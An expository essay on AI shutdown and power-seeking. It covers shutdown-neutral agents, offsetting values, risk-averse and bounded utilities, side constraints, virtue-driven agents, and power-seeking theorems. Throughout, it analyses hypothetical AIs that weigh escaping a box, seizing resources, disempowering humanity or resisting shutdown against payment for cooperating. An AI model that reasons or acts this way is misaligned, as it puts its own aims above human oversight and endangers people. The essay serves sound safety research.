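In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad argues that the measure of usefulness does not reflect a large loss of performance. He describes a grid with two coins, where a round lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent does this half the time, and otherwise collects one coin and stops. Both get the maximum score for usefulness, because each collects everything available in a round of the length it chose. The loss can be as large as one likes. For example, if a long round offered 100 coins and a short one offered 1, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent about 50 on average.

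Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, and Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too. In practice an agent may seldom get to choose its length outright, which would make Thorstad's example less typical. But a similar problem appears in Cullen and colleagues' own small-gain test. In one question the model is drafting a speech for a mayor, and requesting more computing priority would raise the expected score from 5.45 to 5.9. Someone who wanted a good speech would probably want the model to make the request. A neutral model would decline, because the time spent on the request would make the speech worse at both of the model's possible lengths.

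Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that generally preferred to keep running could prefer to stop once people asked it to, either because it cared about their wishes or because it took the request as a sign that something was wrong. Such an agent needs no gap in its preferences, but developers must have succeeded in giving it an offsetting value. Thornley intends POST as a second line of defence in case they fail. He expects it to be easier to train than good values, since the condition is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs.

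Even perfect neutrality would limit only what an agent does to affect when it is shut down. Suppose an AI running the factory could seize the family's field, gaining ten extra boxes if it were shut down tomorrow and a thousand if it were shut down in a year. It does better by seizing the field however long it runs, so neutrality gives it no reason to refrain. A co-author makes a similar concession in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. An agent that satisfied POST would create further agents if doing so looked worthwhile however long it ran. He adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the original wouldn't give anything up to delay its shutdown by hiding what it does, so people would probably notice in time to intervene.

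## How strong, and of what form, a restraining value must be

An agent that is neutral about shutdown still needs some other value to stop it from seizing the family's field. How strong that value must be depends on what the agent stands to gain, and on whether the value penalizes every unit of resources, attaches one large penalty to a particular act, or rules out the act altogether.

### A cost on every unit

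Take again the agent whose goals each yield ln(1 + x) points from x units of resources. When acquiring had no downside, it took every unit it could get. Now suppose that each unit costs it k points, either because acquiring takes effort or because the agent minds some harm that acquiring does. It goes on until the next unit adds no more than k. If it divides X units evenly between n goals of equal weight, the next unit adds 1/(1 + X/n) points, which equals k when

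X = n(1/k − 1)

With k = 0.1, the agent stops at 9 units with one goal, 18 with two and 90 with ten. More goals still mean more acquisition, as the first view predicts, but the agent now stops at some point.

This calculation gives each new goal full weight. If the goals share a fixed total weight instead, each of ten goals has a tenth of the weight a single goal would have. The next unit then adds 1/(n + X) points, and the agent stops at X = 1/k − n. That is 9 units with one goal and 8 with two. With ten goals the agent acquires none, because the first unit would add only as many points as it takes away.

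So extra goals restrain an agent only if they dilute its ambitions without diluting the offsetting value. If they dilute both, k shrinks to k/n and the stopping points return to 9, 18 and 90. A manager who takes up nine hobbies may want less for each of them, but that protects the family next door only if she still cares about the family as much as before.

What k represents also matters. If it is mostly effort, better technology will reduce it, and a fall from 0.1 to 0.001 leads the agent with one goal to acquire 999 units instead of 9. If k reflects the harm that acquiring resources does to other people, it stays the same as long as that harm does, however skilled the agent becomes.

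If an agent values every unit of a resource equally and loses a fixed amount for each unit it takes, it will take either everything or nothing. For example, an agent that gains 0.11 points per unit takes everything if it loses 0.10 points per unit, but nothing if it loses 0.12. A developer who made the offsetting value slightly too weak could therefore end up with unlimited acquisition instead of none.

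### A loss that comes only once

Disempowering humanity is more like a single large loss than a penalty on each unit of resources gained, because afterward the agent could expand with nobody in its way. Suppose a very advanced agent could reach 10⁵⁰ units of resources in total. If it has 10 units and a single goal that assigns ln(1 + x) points to having x units, getting everything would gain it ln(1 + 10⁵⁰) − ln(11), or about 113 points. If the only way to do so is to disempower people, and the agent values that at −120 points, it refuses. It would keep refusing until the available resources reached about 10⁵³ units.

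The table compares this agent with one that has a linear goal and one that has a bounded goal, meaning a score that can never rise above a ceiling. Each agent's gain is measured on its own scale, so the relevant comparison is how the gain grows along each row.

| Points from x units | Gain from 10 to 1,000 units | Gain from 10 to 10⁵⁰ units | Gain from 10 to 10¹⁰⁰ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 990 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
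| ln(1 + x) | 4.5 | 113 | 228 |
| 1 − e^(−0.1x) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A loss of 120 points does not deter the linear agent, and neither would a loss of 120 trillion, because a big enough prize outweighs any fixed loss. Thorstad calls this problem rapid swamping. A loss of 0.4 points is enough to deter the bounded agent, however big the prize. A modest concern for people could therefore restrain one agent completely while a much stronger concern had no effect on another.

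The loss needed to deter an agent also depends on how many goals it has. An agent with ten logarithmic goals at full weight, and one unit for each, would gain about 1,121 points from 10⁵⁰ units, so the loss would have to be roughly ten times as large as for an agent with one such goal.

A one-off loss also stops restraining the agent once the agent has accepted it. If the factory manager minds evicting the family but not keeping their land afterwards, she has no reason to give it back. An agent that had already disempowered people for a small gain would have no further reason not to take the rest.

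### Cooperation and aggression

These calculations assume that the agent would succeed. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such an AI has to weigh the expected utility of cooperating against that of attacking, including the chance that the attack fails. A lower chance of success makes an attack less attractive to the AI as well as less dangerous. Shulman suggested that if people cannot make AI robustly safe, they could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

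In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon describes an AI confined to a box. The AI thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a reward. If the AI values the universe at one point and being shut down at zero, it should cooperate if it is sure of the reward and values it at more than 0.8 points.

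Whether a small reward can be worth that much depends on the AI's goal. Salamon considers AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, the AI prefers the gamble. If the maximum is far more than the universe could hold, the AI might stake everything on a 10⁻²⁰ chance that strange physics would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies. Salamon thinks even this AI might be fairly cautious about conflict, because its physics experiments would not improve in proportion to its share of the universe.

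In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill develop the idea into a proposal for training. They want AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their preferred utility function has the bounded form 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α (0.01 in their main example) sets how quickly extra money loses its value.

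A comparison shows why they want a ceiling. Suppose an agent starts with nothing and has a 50% chance of seizing 10⁵⁰ units, but gets nothing if it fails. People offer to pay it to cooperate instead. The table gives the smallest payment that makes cooperating at least as attractive to the agent as trying to seize the units.

| Points from x units | Payment needed if the agent is sure of getting it | Payment needed if it thinks there is a 51% chance of getting it |
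|---|---|---|
| x | Half of everything | 98% of everything |
| ln(1 + x) | 10²⁵ units | About a tenth of everything |
| 1 − e^(−0.01x) | 70 units | 394 units |

The logarithmic agent would accept a tiny fraction of the universe if it trusted people completely, but it wants about a tenth if the chance of payment is 51%. Diminishing returns are therefore not always enough to make an agent accept a small share. The bounded agent settles for $394, which Forethought calculates is the present value of a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with a much smaller α, 0.000001, would need about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for the work of a superintelligence.

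The AI holds back because ruling the world is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. This restraint doesn't require an offsetting value, and the AI may have no objection to ruling the world or to killing people on the way. The restraint therefore fails when the AI thinks victory is more likely than payment. With a 52% chance of victory and a 51% chance of payment, no offer would be large enough, because no sum of money can be worth more than one point to the AI. Salamon likewise said that deals are possible only in a middle range, where an AI is strong enough to be a threat but not strong enough to be sure of winning.

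An AI can also be too risk-averse. Forethought gives the example of an AI that would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than earn $394 with a 51% chance of payment.

The larger uncertainty is whether risk aversion learned in training would carry over to much higher stakes. Developers can train an AI on gambles of up to $1,000 and test it on gambles of up to $100,000, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. According to Forethought, in early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes extended substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a defender of the proposal was unsure that anyone could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse, but thought the chance was high enough to justify trying.

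### Aims that can be met in full

Shulman's demands, which take few resources to satisfy, are satiable aims, so they face Bostrom's objection that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might never finish checking that it had them. Bostrom accepts that the benefits of further checks would diminish steeply, but says the agent would keep checking as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

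Suppose success is worth one point and the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Each check uses one unit of resources and removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, so the first adds 0.009 points, the second 0.0009, and so on. If the agent loses 0.001 points for each unit it uses, it makes one check and stops. Making that loss a thousand times smaller, a millionth of a point, leads to only three more checks.

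Doubt might shrink more slowly than this. If x units of checking reduced it only to 0.01/(1 + x), an agent that lost a millionth of a point per unit would stop at 99 units, and one that lost a trillionth would stop at about 100,000. The agent acquires without limit only if it loses nothing by acquiring more, which is the condition Bostrom attached.

Another goal can give the agent a reason to stop checking, since resources spent on checking can't be used for that goal. But if the goal is open-ended, the agent will redirect those resources to it and keep acquiring more. An offsetting value stops both the checking and the acquiring.

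The value needn't be strong. If the agent is already 99% sure it has succeeded, no amount of further checking could add more than 0.01 points, so it would refuse to harm anyone for better equipment if the harm counted for minus 0.02. Stopping someone who had a 40% chance of melting down the paperclips would be worth more, 0.4 points. But success is never worth more than one point, so an offsetting value of more than one point is always enough.

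Real systems may have several such aims at once. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but can drive almost anyone to steal if there is no honest way to eat. It proposes that developers find out what an AI wants that is easy to provide, such as a high score, and provide nearly all of it unless they catch the AI undermining them. If they provided 99% of what the AI could want, and it were 90% confident that they would keep doing so, it would try to take over only if it put its chance of success above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%.

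That reasoning fails if the AI has other aims that take a lot of resources to satisfy. In one example in the essay, preferences that are easy to satisfy make up 90% of an AI's motivation, and ambitious, misaligned ones make up the other 10%. Once the easy preferences were satisfied, the ambitious ones would determine most of what the AI does, although it would still have a good deal to lose if people caught it. This AI resembles the agent with nineteen satiable aims and one open-ended aim. Developers may also struggle to find out what an AI wants. In trials described in the essay, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own.

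A deadline is another way to limit an aim. In the second essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith points out that an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Salamon describes an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, which would take several seconds. She adds that it might tamper with the clock that measures its time or, if its designers gave it a better notion of time, try to invent a time machine.

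### Set points and the worst-off goal

A homeostatic aim can make extra resources harmful, whereas a satiable aim only makes them useless. The body, for example, needs some salt, but too much is as dangerous as too little. Suppose an agent wants to hold 100 units of resources and loses 0.01(X − 100)² points for holding X units. It loses one point if it holds 10 units too many, and 100 points if it holds 100 too many.

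If the agent also has a linear goal worth one point per unit, it stops at 150, because each further unit carries a larger penalty than the last. With a constant penalty per unit, a linear goal led the agent to take everything or nothing. If the linear goal were ten times as strong, the agent would stop at 600. That is much higher but still a limit, so developers could misjudge the goal's strength by quite a lot without creating an agent that sought everything.

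Whether a set point limits resource acquisition depends on what it regulates. A heating system designed to keep a room at 20°C has a set point for temperature but not for its own resources. It could acquire batteries without limit to guard against ever less likely power cuts, as Bostrom's agent might acquire equipment for checking paperclips. A set point for the system's own resources would discourage this. But the system might then give the extra batteries to a second machine that would use them on its behalf, so the set point would have to cover those too.

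Most agents with set points will have several and need a way to combine them. Simple addition lets a great success on one aim make up for disaster on another. A maximin rule avoids this by choosing the option whose least satisfied aim is satisfied most, but it would give up a huge improvement in one aim for a tiny improvement in the least satisfied one. Peter Vamplew, Ben Smith, Roland Pihlakas and their colleagues have worked on softer versions, known as soft maximin, that give most weight to the least satisfied aims but still count the others.

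One rule of this kind can allow small losses but comes close to vetoing large ones. It scores a gain of g on any aim as ln(1 + g) and a loss of l as 1 − e^l, then adds up the scores. Suppose the manager applies it to output and to the family's welfare. She would accept a loss of 1 for the family in return for a gain of about 5 in output. For a loss of 3, she would need a gain of almost 200 million, and for a loss of 5, about 10⁶⁴, which is more than everything within reach in the earlier examples.

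Such a rule is compatible with Harsanyi's theorem if the adjusted scores are the agent's actual utilities for each aim. The agent then still adds up utilities and takes the expected total. It would violate the independence axiom if it calculated the expected score for each aim before making the adjustment.

Soft maximin, like a committee whose members have vetoes, restrains acquisition only when acquisition sets back at least one aim. The manager would still take the empty field across the road, because taking it sets back none of the manager's aims. Adding target levels for resources or power would change this, because exceeding a target would count as a loss. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can keep several such aims in balance over a long task.

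### Prices and prohibitions

Carlsmith's essay also explains when seizing power is worthwhile for an agent. He compares the agent's best way of going rogue with its best alternative, and distinguishes four attitudes. Satisfaction is how good the agent considers the alternative. Ambition is how much it values the power it would gain, inhibition is how much it minds what it would have to do to gain it, and failure aversion is how much it minds trying and failing.

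His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to leave her normal life and go on the run. Suppose the money is worth 100 points to her in those circumstances, the lying and stealing count for minus 30, failure counts for minus 80, and keeping her job is worth 20. The attempt scores

0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 80 = −5

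so she stays in her job. If her chance of success rose to 95%, the attempt would score 62.5 and she would steal the money. Her inhibition would have to be about 75 points, not 30, to stop her.

Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk have focused on a superintelligence that could take over very easily and in many ways. Failure aversion hardly matters to such an agent. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can look for a path that avoids them. If it minds lying, for example, it may find a way to take over without lying. Its choice then depends mainly on whether it prefers having the power to its best alternative, and even a slight preference could be enough.

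A restraining value is therefore more robust if it concerns the outcome of a plan. If an agent minded people losing control of their future, however it happened, switching to a different method of taking control would not remove its objection. In Carlsmith's terms, this value would reduce the agent's ambition rather than add to its inhibition.

In this framework, a large enough gain outweighs an inhibition, unlike a side constraint, which is the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a rule that excludes certain acts whatever they would achieve. If the manager's refusal to evict families is a side constraint, nobody needs to work out how many points the family should count for, because eviction is ruled out however large the gain.

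A side constraint also applies only to the agent's own acts. Suppose a rival developer is about to evict two families, and the manager can stop him only by evicting one family herself. If she counts every eviction as minus 30, whoever carries it out, she should evict the family and save 30 points. A side constraint against evicting people would forbid this. An agent that wants as few evictions as possible also has a reason to seek power over developers, landlords and courts, because that would let it prevent more of them, whereas a constraint against carrying out evictions gives it no such reason.

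But making a rule absolute does not make it cover more acts. A prohibition on eviction, like LeCun's safeguard terms, leaves other routes open, such as buying the only road to the farm. Nor can the prohibition cover all power-seeking, because, as Carlsmith observes, an AI that runs a company can be averse only to the unintended kinds.

### Small chances of breaking a rule

Absolute rules become harder to follow when the agent is unsure what its actions will do. Every truck that leaves the factory has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. If the manager's rule forbids anything that might kill someone, she cannot send out a truck or do much else.

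It would be worse for her to rank safety strictly above profits and consider profits only to break ties. She would spend her whole budget to reduce the chance of a death from one in a billion to one in ten billion, then look for more money to reduce it further. Bostrom's certainty objection is strongest here, because no loss lower in the ranking can outweigh any gain in safety. An agent that gave safety absolute priority might want unlimited resources to increase it.

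A threshold rule avoids this, for example by excluding only acts with more than a 1% chance of killing someone. But it would allow a thousand acts with a 0.1% chance each, which together would have a 63% chance of causing at least one death. A capable agent could therefore divide a forbidden plan into permitted steps. The rule could instead limit the total risk over the agent's lifetime, but an agent that ran for long enough would use up its allowance and then be unable to act.

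Another option is to replace the absolute rule with a large but finite penalty. If a death counts for minus 1,000 points, a one-in-a-million chance of causing one lowers the agent's expected score by 0.001 points, which is small enough for ordinary deliveries to be worthwhile. With an open-ended goal, a big enough prize would again outweigh the penalty. But if the agent can gain at most one point in total, it would never accept more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone. Dividing the plan into steps wouldn't get around this limit. The expected penalties for all the steps could not add up to more than one point, so their combined risk would also stay within one in a thousand, provided that the agent could not lose points and earn them again. A finite penalty and a bounded goal together therefore provide most of the protection people want from a side constraint, and still let the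 agent act when the risk is remote.

The limit on how much gains can count needs to be paired with a limit on how much losses can count. The function that Forethought recommends has no lower limit, so very bad outcomes can count for an enormous amount. In one of Forethought's examples, a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare is told to do something that would almost certainly help people a great deal but would slightly raise the chance of a hellish future. The AI might refuse, and might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates.

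Payment reduces this problem, because the AI could spend the money on making a catastrophe slightly less bad, which it values almost as much as preventing the catastrophe. Suppose obeying an instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by m, and the AI has a probability q of being able to spend its payment if the catastrophe happens. Obeying then multiplies the risk of a catastrophe that the AI can't make less bad by m(1 − q), so the AI obeys if m is less than 1/(1 − q). It tolerates up to a doubling of the risk if q is 50%, and up to a tenfold increase if q is 90%. But when the original risk is very small, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would then obey only if q were above 99.9%. Forethought advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained aim of maximising welfare, and to constrain any concern for welfare by respect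 for rules, laws and instructions.

### Acting from virtue

People who keep their promises usually act as a trustworthy person would, without working out the probability of each possible breach. In *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents?* (2025), Matt MacDermott asked whether AIs acting from virtues would still want to take over the world. The agent he imagined predicts consequences and makes plans, but its planning serves a larger process that tries to embody virtues such as loyal friendship. He saw no obvious reason why taking over the world would be the best way to be a loyal friend, or even some odd variant of one.

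One commenter answered that more power would help an agent act on any virtue. For example, an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to others could gain a lot of power and enforce equality on everyone. The reply was that a virtue-driven agent would take the virtuous action now instead of trying to produce as much virtue as possible. An honest agent would not lie today even if the lie would let it make a hundred honest reports next year, whereas an agent that maximised honest reports would.

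Another comment makes the distinction more exact with the example of an agent whose job is to record events in a log. If its goal is for the log to match the events, it can succeed by changing the events to fit what it has already written, whereas an agent that simply has the habit of writing down what happened has no reason to interfere with anything. The habit would be a kind of honesty, and the commenter thought the same behaviour would be hard to specify in general as a goal about outcomes.

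An agent that cared only about its present act would plan poorly, though, since even honest people try to keep their jobs and reputations so that they can do good work later. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* describes a middle course, in which an ideal agent aims to act well over its whole life by doing things that are themselves good and tend to lead to more good acts. Such an agent would prepare for the future without lying to do so.

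One commenter on MacDermott's question argued that if developers knew how to keep a planning system serving a set of virtues, they could probably use the same method to keep it serving people. Until they know how, the planner might pursue its own aims and treat the virtues as obstacles. The commenter also thought that easy, bounded tasks would give a virtuous agent no reason to take over, but that for a very difficult task, such as preventing other AIs from taking over, the easiest method might often be to gain enough power to rule the world. MacDermott replied that the virtue behind the task might limit which methods the agent considered.

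Virtues do leave more room for judgement than absolute rules. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT had once refused to use a racial slur to save millions of hypothetical lives, but had agreed when someone repeated the experiment. Two answers are very weak evidence about the model, but most people would think the refusal put a sensible rule above its purpose. An agent with good judgement would make the exception, but it would also have to recognise when someone had invented an emergency to persuade it that seizing power was virtuous.

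## What the power-seeking theorems say about agents with many values

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), is the best-known mathematical work on how many agents would have a value that restrains them. They proved that in many environments, most of the goals an agent could have give it a reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. The proof covers agents with many values as well as agents with one, but what it implies about their behaviour depends on what "most" means.

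### States, rewards and power

In Turner and colleagues' model, an environment is a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. Each state has a reward, a number for how good it is to spend one step there. The agent's rewards are added up over time, and a discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 81%. Turner and colleagues study only agents that follow an optimal policy, which always chooses the actions with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

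They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power that a state gives an agent, they imagine drawing its rewards at random, work out the best total it could get from that state, and average the result over all possible draws:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best total from s − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

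Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 0.5. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With 10 states its power is 0.91, and with 100 it is 0.99. Extra options keep adding power in this example, but each adds less than the last.

### Two rooms and a shutdown state

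In the paper's main example, an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, and the agent can't return from either. Beyond its doorway, each room has an upper and a lower place. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower place, but from the upper place it must move back down on the next step.

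With random rewards between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has a power of 0.50 in the shutdown state, 0.58 in the lower place on the left and 0.67 in either place on the right.

Turner and colleagues also examine which exit most goals favour. They take any set of rewards, rearrange it among the states in every possible way, and count how many arrangements make each exit the best. For example, suppose the agent can end up in five places, worth 0, 3, 5, 6 and 10 points per step, and wants the highest long-run average. There are 120 ways to assign these rewards to the five places.

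| Best exit | Arrangements out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 52 |
| Left-hand room | 42 |
| Shutdown | 26 |

The general proof pairs arrangements of rewards. For any arrangement in which the agent does best by going left, we can swap the rewards of the left-hand room with those of the matching places on the right. The agent then does best by going right, because it can do everything there that it could do on the left. Every arrangement that favours the left therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so at least as many arrangements favour the right as the left. A similar swap shows that at least as many arrangements favour a room in which the agent has somewhere to stay as favour shutdown.

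This argument guarantees only that, among the arrangements that favour one side over the other, at least half favour the side with more options. The share can be much larger. If an agent could stay in any of 1,000 states, one of them shutdown, and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 arrangements. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen but a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that are nothing like the game's usual score.

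The agent's behaviour also depends on how patient it is. If γ is 0 and rewards are random, the agent cares only about the next state and is as likely to go left as right. The paper's broadest result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run.

The more powerful option is also not always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two positions. From the first it can reach three end states, and from the second it can reach only two of them, but sooner. With random rewards, the first position gives more power, 0.75 against 0.67. But two times out of three, the agent's favourite end state is one of the two it can reach sooner from the second position, so choosing the first would delay it.

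### Where an offsetting value fits in the count

An agent with many values can still have a single reward function if it can combine its values into one number for each state. Suppose the factory manager could use the family's field for an extension, a warehouse or a car park, worth 10, 8 and 5 points to her. She counts the family's loss as −30, so the three uses score −20, −22 and −25. Leaving the field alone scores 0, so she chooses that.

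The theorem covers her because she has one lasting outcome if she leaves the field and three if she takes it. Her four scores can be arranged among these outcomes in 24 ways, and taking the field is the best choice in 18 of them. But she has only one of those arrangements, so the count across all 24 gives her no reason to take the field.

The manager gives all three uses a low score for the same reason, her concern for the family, but the count also includes rearrangements that score the three uses very differently. One gives 0 to the warehouse, −20 to the extension, −22 to the car park and −25 to leaving the field alone. A manager with these scores would gladly evict the family for a warehouse but would be almost as unhappy to do it for a car park as to leave them where they are. It is hard to imagine what values would lead anyone to have these preferences.

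Suppose instead that we treat the concern as a single value and vary only whether she minds the family's loss or welcomes it. She then leaves the field alone in one of the two cases. If the field had 1,000 possible uses, none worth more than 30 points, rearranging the scores of the outcomes would make restraint the best choice only once in 1,001 times. Varying the concern as a whole would still make it best in one case out of two. How rare restraint appears therefore depends heavily on what we vary. Neither figure is the probability that training would produce a manager who takes the field.

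Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. But they add that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

A reward function can also be rare among the possible ones but easy to write down. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a method that rewards an agent for finishing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. The penalty acts as an offsetting value, because gaining a lot of power would change what the agent could do. The method made agents more cautious in small grid worlds, even when the other tasks were random, and worked in more complex environments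 based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of a grid of cells governed by simple rules. It shows that a designer can deliberately choose an unusual reward function, which a count of arrangements doesn't take into account. Turner does not claim that the method reliably stops agents from seeking power.

### Agents that settle for less, and agents that learn

Real systems seldom find the best possible plan, but Turner showed that the result does not depend on optimal choices, in work with Prasad Tadepalli that forms a chapter of Turner's dissertation. For the result to hold, a decision procedure only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as which outcomes earn reward, can redirect it towards different outcomes.

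For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. It finds two of them good enough and picks between those two at random. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards to the states, shutdown is good enough half of the time, and the agent then picks it half of the time, so it ends up shut down in 25% of cases. An agent that always chose the best state would also end up shut down in 25% of cases if all four rewards were different. Being easily satisfied doesn't make shutdown more likely here, although an agent that is satisfied with what it already has may have no reason to seek more.

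Turner also found a lower bound on the share of settings that lead to power-seeking, and the bound rises with the amount of power at stake. He predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Like the original theorem, this prediction is about possible objectives, and developers don't choose among those at random.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the result to trained systems by conjecturing that different training rewards would give an agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings of the reward would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), who quotes the conjecture in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that it goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs its own argument.

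In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it has to choose in a new situation whether to shut down.

This is closer to what we want to know, because training now rules out many goals, but many may remain. If the manager's training included only offers worth up to 20 points, it would be consistent with a concern for the family worth 30 points, with one worth 3,000, and with a habit of refusing offers below 21. To get a probability, we have to decide how likely each of these goals is. Treating all ways of filling in the untested cases as equally likely would bring back the problem with rearrangements, though over a smaller set of cases.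 A system that has learned a general concern for people would be more likely to apply it in new cases than that assumption implies.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad makes this point against the original theorem. He distinguishes two readings of the claim that most arrangements of an agent's rewards favour avoiding shutdown. If the claim is about how that agent will act, the other arrangements are irrelevant, because the agent acts on the rewards it has, and any uncertainty about them is already part of its expected score. If the claim is about agents that developers might easily have built instead, it matters a great deal for safety, but it needs evidence that a slightly different design or training environment would have scrambled the agent's values.

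Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 point, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange those numbers among the four actions, 18 make a crime the best option, and adding more crimes to the list would increase that share. He doubts that he could easily have had any of those other sets of values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Likewise, he says, a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

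The example is a good reason not to infer likely behaviour from a count of arrangements. It is less reassuring about artificial agents because, as Turner also points out, an AI can know what people want and still follow its own objective. Training can also go wrong without scrambling the agent's values. A manager whose values were recognisably close to the ones her designers wanted could still evict the family if she gave too little weight to their loss.

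Thorstad uses an example called Dreamland to challenge the way the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 95 states and there are four places to settle elsewhere, about 96% of the ways to arrange the rewards put the highest one in Dreamland. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there.

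If that is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. If it is wrong, that is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, and then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer, but points out that it also undermines the argument about shutdown, which relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

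A defender of the theorem could reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter for many goals. A world full of paperclips is very different from one full of diamonds, whereas hardly any goal depends on which sheep the agent is counting. If we count only differences that matter for plausible goals, Dreamland counts as about one state and the outside world still counts as many. This reply would be reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which goals are plausible, which the mathematics was supposed to make unnecessary.

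Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they do not prove it. An agent could seek power, in their sense, in order to save the whales. Tarsney makes a related point with a group of friends ordering pizza, who would all accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

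### Biases from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent is likely to do if we know nothing about its desires. He treats the desires as randomly drawn and finds that the agent is more likely to make some choices than others. According to Thorstad's summary, these are choices that preserve the agent's options, preserve its current goals, or leave less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't find a general tendency to seek power.

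A small example shows how weak such a tendency can be. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and it values each of the four at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, so it is less likely than A or B to have a very high value. The agent chooses the coin toss about 29% of the time, and A and B about 35% of the time each. That is a real bias against leaving things to chance, but it is too weak to predict with much confidence what a particular agent would do.

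Gallow also argues that disempowering people may not preserve an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that tends to prefer having more options won't necessarily try to make them as secure as possible. These points weaken the argument that agents would seize control to keep their options open, but they don't show that agents with random desires would be safe, because controlling people could still serve the particular goals of many such agents.

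### When power cannot be ranked

Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. He also starts with random goals, but drops the assumption that rewards accumulate from step to step. His agent maximises expected utility, making a series of choices, with chance events along the way, that lead to a final outcome. Utilities are assigned to outcomes at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules out no pattern of utilities, except that all outcomes are almost never equally good.

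Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Suppose a new position would let an agent do everything it can do now and also achieve its goals slightly better, whatever they are, as extra money or energy might. An agent with random goals is then practically certain to prefer the new position, and would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. If the new position only adds some options, the agent is more likely to choose it than not, but may have no use for the new options.

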